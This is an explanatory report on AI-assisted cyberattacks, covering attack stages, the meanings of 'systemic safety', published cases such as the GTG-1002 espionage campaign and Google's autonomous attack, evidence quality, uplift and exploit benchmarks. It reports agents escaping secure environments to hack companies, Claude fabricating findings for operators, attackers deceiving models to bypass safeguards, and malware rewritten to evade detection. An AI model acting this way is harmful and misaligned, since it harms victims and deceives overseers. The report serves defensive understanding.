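# Misuse of AI in cyberattacks and the safety of the settings in which AI is deployed

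## What is AI misuse in a cyberattack, and what does systemic safety mean?

AI misuse in a cyberattack is the deliberate use of an AI system to break into, steal from or damage somebody else's computers. The AI may do a small part of the work, such as wording a deceptive email, or it may do most of it. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

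Developers can respond by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Systemic safety means trying to reduce the risk by also changing what surrounds a model: who can use it, which other systems it can reach, and how well its likely targets defend themselves. The word "systemic" has at least three established meanings in this field, and readers who confuse them will misread much of the writing on AI and cyberattacks.

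### The stages of an attack

Suppose a criminal group wants money and has no particular victim in mind. It searches the internet for companies that use a certain remote-login product and finds Marlock Haulage, an invented firm with 200 employees, 60 lorries and one overworked computer manager. The group then reads Marlock's website and its employees' public profiles to learn who runs what, a step called reconnaissance.

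Next, the group breaks in using a programming mistake in the login product that lets an outsider enter without a password. A flaw like this, in software or in how it is configured, is a vulnerability, and code or a procedure that uses it is an exploit. The product's maker found the mistake three weeks ago and released a patch, an update that repairs it. Marlock has not installed the patch, so the exploit works. If the group had found the mistake before the maker knew of it or could repair it, the group would have held a zero-day, and Marlock would have had no patch to install.

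The login server holds nothing worth stealing, but from there the group obtains an administrator's password and moves through the network to the machines that hold the customer contracts and the dispatch schedule. It copies the contracts, scrambles the schedule so that lorry drivers don't know where to go, and demands payment.

Specialists divide this sequence into different numbers of stages. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) has four: survey, delivery (reaching a position from which to use a vulnerability), breach, and "affect", which covers both the movement through Marlock's network and the theft at the end. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a much more detailed public catalogue, ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' actions under 15 goals. They include reconnaissance, initial access, lateral movement (going from machine to machine), exfiltration (stealing data) and impact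 (disrupting or destroying systems). Attackers do not need all 15, and persistent ones repeat a stage that failed. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October 2026 edition, which adds AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure alongside the older methods.

Official definitions of a vulnerability are often wider than the one above. The NCSC includes user mistakes and intended features that attackers can misuse. NIST, the American standards agency, includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, and allows that an event may trigger a weakness by accident. Under these wider definitions, an employee who gives a password to a convincing stranger is a vulnerability. The narrower definition is more useful for asking whether somebody can repair the software in time.

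Only attackers with skill and money used to be able to find zero-days. In 2016 the NCSC reported that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and it distinguished "bespoke" methods, which attackers develop for a purpose, from "commodity" tools that anyone can find online. Once a bespoke method became known, it usually turned into a commodity, sometimes within days, and anyone who had not yet installed the patch was exposed to many more attackers.

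In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warned that machine learning (ML) might make cyberattacks more accessible, potent, fast and stealthy, and that a model tuned for hacking could sharply lower the skill an attacker needs. They called the severity of the risk speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An agent that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for the group targeting Marlock.

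### Models, agents and where they run

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A language model takes in text and produces text. If a member of the criminal group asked a chatbot about the login product, the chatbot might answer, but the person would still have to do everything else by hand.

An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It differs from a chatbot largely in its scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold gives the model a task, runs whichever tool the model calls for (such as a web browser or a program that executes code), returns the result, keeps notes, and repeats the cycle until the agent reaches the goal or somebody stops it. The same model can therefore hold a conversation in one scaffold and break into computers in another. The European Union's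 AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that developers can build into many products, and a general-purpose AI system as a product based on such a model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents pose a particular risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. That autonomy may be what attracts criminals, since one person can leave several agents working on several victims.

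It also matters whose computer the model runs on. Most users of the best-known models send requests to a provider, which runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer. The provider can therefore watch for suspicious patterns, block a request or close an account. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone without its developer's involvement. Alex Stamos, who teaches a course on online trust and safety at Stanford, describes the consequences in *AI Safety Part I* (2026). A provider that learns of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, can fix the weakness centrally and immediately. Nobody can do that for copies that people have already downloaded. The download also leaves out the filters, monitoring and usage limits that a provider adds on its own servers. The only safeguard it includes is the model's trained tendency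 to refuse, which users can remove.

Open weights also have advantages. Outsiders can inspect them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to their research and commercial value, especially for people with fewer resources. The distinction between open and closed models is not entirely clear, because a company can host an open-weight model for paying customers and monitor them as closely as any other provider would. However, a customer who doesn't want to be monitored can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

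### Misuse, attacks on AI and accidents

Misuse requires someone who intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it. It differs from an attack on an AI system, though people easily confuse the two. Stamos uses the term "AI security" for defence against jailbreaks, model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. If Marlock used an AI assistant to sort its mail, and a stranger's email tricked the assistant into forwarding the customer contracts, that would be an attack on an AI system. The group that used an AI to break through the login product was misusing AI to attack a haulage company.

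Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, trace the distinction to two traditions. Safety work aims to prevent harm that a system does to the world around it, and has mostly dealt with accidents. Security work aims to protect the system itself, and assumes an opponent. The two lead to different mathematical problems. Write *d* for the defender's choices and *H* for the harm that results. A safety engineer can often treat the situations *x* that a system will meet as draws from a fairly stable distribution, and look for the *d* that makes average harm smallest:

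min over *d* of E[*H*(*d*, *x*)].

In security the situation is somebody else's move. The opponent picks the attack *a* that does the most harm given the defence, and the defender has to plan for that choice:

min over *d* of max over *a* of *H*(*d*, *a*).

The second problem is harder because a defence that works well on average may still have a gap, and the opponent will look for it. The work also never ends, since each side adapts to the other. Misuse has features of both problems. The harm falls on the outside world, as in a safety problem, but a person causes it on purpose and will try again if the first attempt fails. A measure that works well against accidents may therefore do poorly against misuse. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that training models to refuse reduces accidental harm, but that jailbreaks still get round it.

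A jailbreak connects the two kinds of attack, because the group may have to defeat a model's safeguards before it can use the model to attack Marlock. Some critics had dismissed jailbreaks because the answers they extracted, on bomb-making for instance, were too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues replied that the safeguard is worth defending in its own right, since the harm it prevents was likely to grow as models improved. For cyberattacks, their reply has proved more accurate than the criticism.

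Misuse also differs from an attack that nobody ordered. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, report that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One of the victims, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Such an attack may look much like a criminal's to the victim, and may pass through the same stages. The difference is who caused it, which is how Stamos sorts AI harms. In misuse a human uses AI as a tool, while in an accident the AI system does the damage without anyone intending it. Rules that identify and exclude malicious customers do little to prevent accidents when the developer itself is operating the agent.

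European law also uses "misuse" in a looser sense. The AI Act has a category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission page defines as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An honest but careless employee could commit it, because it doesn't require the intention to harm that defines misuse in the stricter sense.

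### Three meanings of "systemic"

Hendrycks and colleagues made systemic safety one of four research problems for the field, along with robustness (withstanding attacks and highly unusual events), monitoring and alignment. They argued that ML systems are more likely to fail or fall into the wrong hands if their surroundings are insecure or turbulent. They compared this to the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political tension made nuclear weapons very unsafe even though the technology was dependable. They proposed using machine learning to make the surroundings safer. Half of the programme concerned better forecasts and advice for political and military leaders. The other half was cyberdefence, using models to detect intruders, find vulnerabilities and eventually write patches. They thought methods of attack and defence might become less alike than in the past, so they urged researchers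 to choose clearly defensive work.

Systemic safety in this sense is narrower than the name suggests. Their scheme puts the detection of malicious users under monitoring rather than systemic safety. They regarded policy and governance as integral to safe deployment but left them mostly to others because they were writing for technical researchers. In the Marlock case, systemic safety would be a model that finds the mistake in the login product before the criminals do.

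The British government took up the term in 2024 and gave it a different focus. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* is based on the premise that AI's risks depend on both the models and the systems and infrastructure in which they operate. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, from the same institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), describes the field as covering the wider societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". It uses cyberattacks as an example. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how far a model can support an attack, whereas work on systemic safety examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less so.

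The institute applied the boundary when it awarded grants. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates this with AI-generated misinformation. Grants could fund work to help people recognise trustworthy content, however unreliable the models, but not work to train a more factual model. Projects on education, finance, transport and the food supply also qualified, as did tools to help defenders of computer networks use knowledge of their own systems that attackers lack. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total for a field this broad. A researcher with one of these grants might study how many hauliers depend on the same login product, and how supermarkets would be affected if all those hauliers stopped operating at once.

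The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by what a model can do, whereas systemic safety concerns the setting in which it is deployed. In the European Commission's text, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and can spread at scale through the products and services built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, health, public security or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A weak model that did great damage through careless deployment would not obviously meet the definition.

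*Recital 110* in the AI Act's preamble does consider a model's surroundings. It describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, but also depending on conditions of misuse, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it, and whether users can remove its guardrails. The recital lists offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties of their own, so the capability test still determines whether the legal duties for systemic risk apply. The June 2026 amendment of the Act kept those duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

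The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" in yet another sense, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on the labour market and on human autonomy. It classifies cyberattacks as malicious use. The report notes in a footnote that the EU uses "systemic risks" differently.

From here on, systemic safety means reducing the risk of AI-assisted attacks by changing both the model and the systems around it. This is closest to the British usage, but it excludes schools and labour markets and includes measures taken by a model's provider, such as checks on customers. Remedies can include locking an account or installing a timely software update, whereas the 2021 usage requires them to use machine learning. The definition covers three layers.

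The deployment setting is everything around a model in use: its users, permissions and tools, the systems it connects to, and whoever monitors it. If the criminals used an agent on a provider's servers, the setting would determine whether it could run code or reach Marlock's network, and whether anyone would notice.

Access conditions are the rules on who may use which model, for what purpose and under what checks. They determine whether the group could open an account for the strongest model or would have to settle for one it could download.

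The surrounding infrastructure is the software, services and organisations that an attack reaches. It includes the maker of the login product, Marlock's backups, and the computer manager who had three weeks to install a patch. If he had installed it, that exploit would have failed, no matter which model had helped to write it.

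## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Most public knowledge of AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from companies that sell AI models, computer security or both. Their early reports described AI giving attackers only modest help. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online ledger of published cases, has 27 entries for 2024, in which attackers used AI for tasks such as cloning an executive's voice, researching industrial equipment or writing malware with a chatbot's help. AI was not reported to have run any of these attacks. The ledger has 177 entries for 2026, up to 17 November, and in 79 of them AI carried out attack work.

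### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company noticed on its own service in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside its own scaffold, which divided the work among several copies of the model and tracked progress.

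A person first misled the model about who was asking and why, then began each operation by entering a target. The agents surveyed the target's network, often working on several targets at once, and looked for a vulnerability. When they found one, they wrote an exploit, tested it and filed a report. A person had to approve the break-in before the agents continued. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, tried them on other machines and mapped the network, while people decided whether to use the stolen passwords on the more sensitive systems. Finally, the agents searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and a person chose what to take. Anthropic saw signs that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

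Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than anyone could have typed them. This share is a poor guide to who controlled the operation, because people kept control of the targets, the break-ins and the theft. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a vulnerability, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. The human share of the time was between 1% and 14%, but it included the decision to break in.

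Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied overwhelmingly on free programs that security testers use, which the NCSC would call "commodity" tools, and put its own programming effort into connecting them to the model.

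Some outside specialists were sceptical. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Zugec's criticism was fair, because Anthropic's report contains no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Defenders usually exchange these traces so that others can search their own logs for them.

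Anthropic has since answered part of this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which describes how the group connected Claude to its testing tools and counts 30 separate attack techniques in the campaign. Tentler's objection looks weaker now that other companies have found attackers using agents. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by its threat analysts, describes a suspected Chinese group running agents against a Japanese technology company. But the 80 to 90% figure still rests on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

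### A year of banned accounts

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. To find out what attackers more commonly do, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail to match the user's behaviour with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so the sample was not random. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The data probably leave out people who asked only one vague question about malware, and could count a person with several accounts more than once.

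Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 67% developed malware with Claude, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. In the attack on Marlock Haulage, preparation would mean asking for a better break-in program, while lateral movement would mean letting an agent find its own way from the login server to the dispatch schedule. Access to an agent was no longer unusual, since four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

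Between the first and second halves of the year, attackers' use of AI to build malware and other tools fell by 12%, and their use of it for phishing (sending deceptive messages) fell by 8.6%. Their use of AI to look up the accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, and their use of it to automate data theft rose by 6.2%. These growing uses make most sense for an attacker already inside a victim's systems.

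Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds three parts:

risk = the attacker's threat profile + the model's contribution + actual or potential impact.

Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues added instead, to catch cases such as a user who has built working malware but has no known victim. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

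The rise in scores does not show that attacks succeeded more often, since an account can score highly without any attack having taken place. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their scoring also gives the most weight to hands-on techniques such as lateral movement, so a group of users who turn to those techniques will almost automatically score higher. The change in techniques is a better-supported finding, but a modest one. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a hand-picked set of accounts from one company cannot establish that.

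In their data, an attacker's technical skill correlated surprisingly weakly with the rest of the risk score (*r* = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated about as weakly (*r* = 0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet several low-risk accounts used more techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to GTG-1002's scaffold, which let the model link the stages of an attack together. In the second half of the year, they also saw more people of low and moderate skill using Claude during live operations, whereas earlier they had mostly seen such people use it to prepare.

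### Spies, extortionists and students

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and said they were not typical. All the cyberattacks used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so these cases show what attackers achieved with its weaker models.

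The actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 sought military and diplomatic secrets. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took a particular interest in drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi, to reach guests connected with Ukraine. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

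AI took part in every stage of the attacks. Agents compiled lists of people to deceive, set up the websites and mail servers for phishing, sent the messages and watched for victims who fell for them. They also carried out parts of the intrusions under human direction and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust these workflows.

The agents also maintained the malware. Security companies normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their programs, which forces the spies to write new ones. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round such detections faster than defenders can produce them. This applies less obviously to defences that look for odd behaviour, such as a clerk's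 account copying a whole mailbox at three in the morning, than to those that recognise known malware.

The operators in GTG-50014 wanted money, and Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They appear to have used separate tools and working methods. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another operator broke into a company that provides software to other businesses and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That operator then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

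Operators in this group often gave an agent a stolen password and a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to work out the rest. Anthropic writes that very often the operators may not have understood the systems they were in. In one intrusion, they went from one stolen developer's token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They also stole victims' keys to AI services, which are traded in a market of their own, and used them for further attacks.

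People handled the business side themselves, setting the goals, demanding the ransoms and running a shop for stolen payment cards. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it was extorting. A technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, which the operators put on a public website to press for a ransom. In another case, the operators said they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

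Anthropic places GTG-10007 in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identifies two of its operators as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage. It does not attribute the operation to the Chinese state, although the group collected public military documents of the kind a state intelligence service would want. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company and citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and it gained enough access to a retailer's live systems to show that it could alter them.

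The group also ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its agents took apart the software of security products and network equipment, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit, tried it on a copy in the group's own lab and revised it until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not have been real, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

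Much of this continued while the operators were away, and another 13 agents collected documents on a schedule. The operators built the workflows, read the output and took part in the intrusions. They worked hands-on only against victims inside China, while the automated reconnaissance extended to foreign governments. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

### Google's two firsts

Anthropic mostly sees what happens on its own service. Google also investigates break-ins for clients through its Mandiant unit, so it can come across attacks that used another developer's model.

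In its May 2026 report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Prominent criminals had worked together and planned to use it on many victims at once. The exploit would have let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use. The Associated Press reported that Google shared limited information about the attackers and the target (O'Brien, 2026).

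Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, and did not think the model was its own, Gemini. The style of an exploit is decent evidence of who or what wrote it, but weaker evidence of who or what found the flaw. To support the claim that a model helped find it, Google could also point to the type of flaw, a contradiction in the attacked program's logic that language models are good at noticing and conventional scanning tools tend to miss.

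In the same report, Google found that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. In a more ambitious case, a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and follows the instructions Gemini returns. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that the May findings were likely the "tip of the iceberg", as Claims Journal (2026) reported.

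By September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. A group with alleged links to China had tried to design one with Gemini but had not succeeded. Other attackers were close to full autonomy. ITPro describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and run a password-theft campaign in less than six hours. A person started the campaign, so it was not fully autonomous, but it collected thousands of passwords and other credentials.

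Ten weeks after the September report, Google announced that it had found the fully automated attack it was looking for. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several agents that waited for the makers of widely used software to publish patches. The agents compared the old code with the new to find the flaw each patch fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit for it. Google believes that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. The system would have suited an attack on Marlock, which had not installed a patch.

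Google found attackers who let AI find and exploit security flaws, according to Loupia (2026) in *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter des failles*. It discovered their tool on a server they had left unprotected, where data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google named no group or state, but called the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in their code. The tool was fast and noisy, and left plenty of traces.

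The system ran "without a human in the loop", but people still had to build it, keep it on a server and get access to the models. One of its files contained instructions for where to enter the access keys. Unlike GTG-1002's operators, these people left the decision to attack to the system.

Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition. Four weeks earlier, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) had covered a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites for $50. The AI Hacking Incidents ledger lists 25 attacks that the AI ran on its own. In 2025, Anthropic announced what it called the first attack carried out at scale and "largely" without human intervention. Google's standard is stricter because it covers everything from vulnerability research to the break-in. Even so, a company can only identify the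 first attack that it knows about.

### How good is the evidence?

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built the ledger to learn how much attackers really use AI. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 cases, of which he grades 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. The total changes, and a day later Miessler (2026) gave it as 286 in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, where he warned that he had missed some cases and got others wrong.

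A case counts as "confirmed" if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts, so one company's statement can be enough. Only 57 cases, about a fifth, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and Miessler knows of the remaining 31 only through an incident database.

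Reliance on a single publisher matters more because the publishers have something to gain. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November attack alongside a Google product for defending against such attacks. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the spies also make it crucial for defence. Providers also have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting misuse means admitting that their safeguards let something through. These motives are a reason for caution about words like "first" and "unprecedented", and about percentages that nobody else can check, but they give no particular reason to think that the cases are invented.

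A provider can read what the attacker asked for and what the model replied, but it cannot see the victim's network. If the model tells the attacker that a password works when it doesn't, the provider's logs will contain the same false statement. Claude made this kind of error while working for GTG-1002, so a count of successes needs confirmation from outside the logs. This is a reason to take Anthropic's "handful" of validated intrusions more seriously than we would take a longer list of successes drawn from the transcripts.

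Providers can see little of what attackers do with models run on their own machines. If the criminals who attacked Marlock had downloaded an open-weight model, no AI company would have had a record of their requests. Marlock's investigators would have found a compromised login server and missing contracts, which look much the same whether or not a model helped. Anthropic states that it can see only how Claude is used. It believes that other leading models show similar patterns, which is plausible, but it cannot test this with its own logs. The November attack combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, so even a provider that noticed its own model being used could have missed the rest of the attack.

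Evidence about local models has to come from sources other than AI providers, and it often depends on the attackers' carelessness. In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held the criminals' conversations with AI, stolen passwords, and 46 versions of the program that scrambles victims' files. Such finds are valuable because they don't depend on a provider's account of its own customers. But an attacker who secures the server and deletes telltale comments from the code leaves much less to find. The public record probably overrepresents careless attackers and users of commercial models. In 170 of the ledger's 289 cases, nobody has named the model.

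For similar reasons, a count of reports is not a count of attacks. An attack enters the ledger only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI played a part and publishes the fact:

reported cases = attacks × chance of notice × chance of recognising AI × chance of publication.

The ledger has 80 cases for 2025 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026, but an increase in reporting alone could produce that rise. If there had been 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each period, and 8% were publicly reported in the first and 17.7% in the second, the ledger would have the same counts. Attacks have very likely increased too, since the reported uses of AI have changed along with the number of reports, but one cannot tell from the ledger by how much. The count could also be far too low. Google's researchers told ITPro that one can now assume all threat actors use AI in some capacity, in which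 case the ledger's 289 cases are a tiny fraction of the total.

The entries also differ too much for their number to measure harm. Many concern deepfakes, such as a voice cloned for a fake kidnapping or pictures of Brad Pitt generated for a romance scam. These frauds don't require breaking into a computer, so a stricter definition of a cyberattack would exclude them. Miessler counts each operation once, whatever its size, so a single fraudulent phone call and a campaign against 30 organisations each make one entry.

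## How much does AI add to an attack, and can tests measure it?

Uplift is the gain in speed, scale or depth that AI gives an attacker. Marginal risk is the risk that a particular system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Suppose the criminals who attacked Marlock Haulage would have had no chance of succeeding without AI, a fair chance with a new model, and nearly the same chance with a model they had downloaded a year earlier. AI then gives them a lot of uplift, but the new model's marginal risk is small. A claim that a model is or isn't dangerous is hard to judge without knowing what the attackers would have used instead.

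For one attacker over a given period,

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The marginal risk of a model is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm with the best tools attackers already have. AI can change the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. An agent that works through the night allows more attempts. A better exploit raises the chance of success, although a hasty automated attempt may be less likely to succeed than a careful manual one. An attacker who can target a bank instead of a haulage company does more harm with each success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call these gains volume uplift, efficacy uplift and target uplift in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

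### An invented example

Imagine a criminal who works 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours for each target. He can make two attempts a week, and each has a 10% chance of success. AI then cuts the time per target to two hours, but the automated attempts are cruder and only 4% succeed. Finally, his targets improve their defences, and the chance that an attempt succeeds falls to 1%.

| Situation | Attempts per week | Chance of each | Expected successes per week |
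|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| With AI | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |
| With AI, better-defended targets | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

AI has made each of the criminal's attempts less than half as likely to succeed, but he makes so many more attempts that he succeeds four times as often. A test that measured only his chance of success per attempt would have shown that AI made him less effective.

In the last row, better defences return the risk to its old level, but they don't remove the uplift from AI, because they would also have hindered the attacker without it. If they had cut his original 10% success rate by the same factor, to 2.5%, he could have expected 0.05 successes a week without AI, and AI would still have multiplied that number by four.

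The example treats all successes as equally harmful, though one theft from a supermarket chain may do more damage than 20 thefts from its hauliers. It assumes a single criminal, though easier attacks may attract new ones. It ignores the work that follows a break-in, such as demanding a ransom, which could take days. It also ignores the cost of the AI and the chance that a failed attempt alerts other targets. Finally, it doesn't distinguish between attempts that fail by luck and attempts that a good defence stops, though a single patch might stop all 20 at once.

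### Puzzles and real vulnerabilities

The simplest tests of an AI's hacking ability are isolated puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a piece of secret text, the flag, behind a weakness in a small program or website, and the model has to retrieve it. These puzzles are easy to run and score, but each covers only one skill.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed better than both trends predicted.

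The estimate is poorly supported for the longest tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) so that it could compare older and newer models. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

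Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities are harder. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 of them, and an agent mainly has to reproduce a known flaw by finding an input that triggers it, which is still some way short of an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step with 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn these into an exploit that ran code with unauthorized privileges.

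To check whether an attempt had succeeded, Wang and colleagues placed a flag where only such an exploit could reach it. They also had a second AI agent read the record of each attempt to check that the first had used the flaw it was given, not an easier one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 problems (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. In these runs, both the models' safeguards and the standard defences that make such flaws harder to exploit were switched off. Switching those defences on reduced the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

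GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per problem, or roughly $260 per working exploit, including the cost of failed attempts. Even a 13% success rate can therefore be a good bargain for an attacker, at least if the attacker already knows about the flaws.

Later models have done better. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reports that a special version of GPT-5.5 for defenders scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and 85.6% on CyberGym, so it was much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's analysis of OpenAI's September 2026 model of that name, reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a smaller benchmark, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones during training. Either way, the 100% score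 was a poor guide to how the model would do on newly found flaws.

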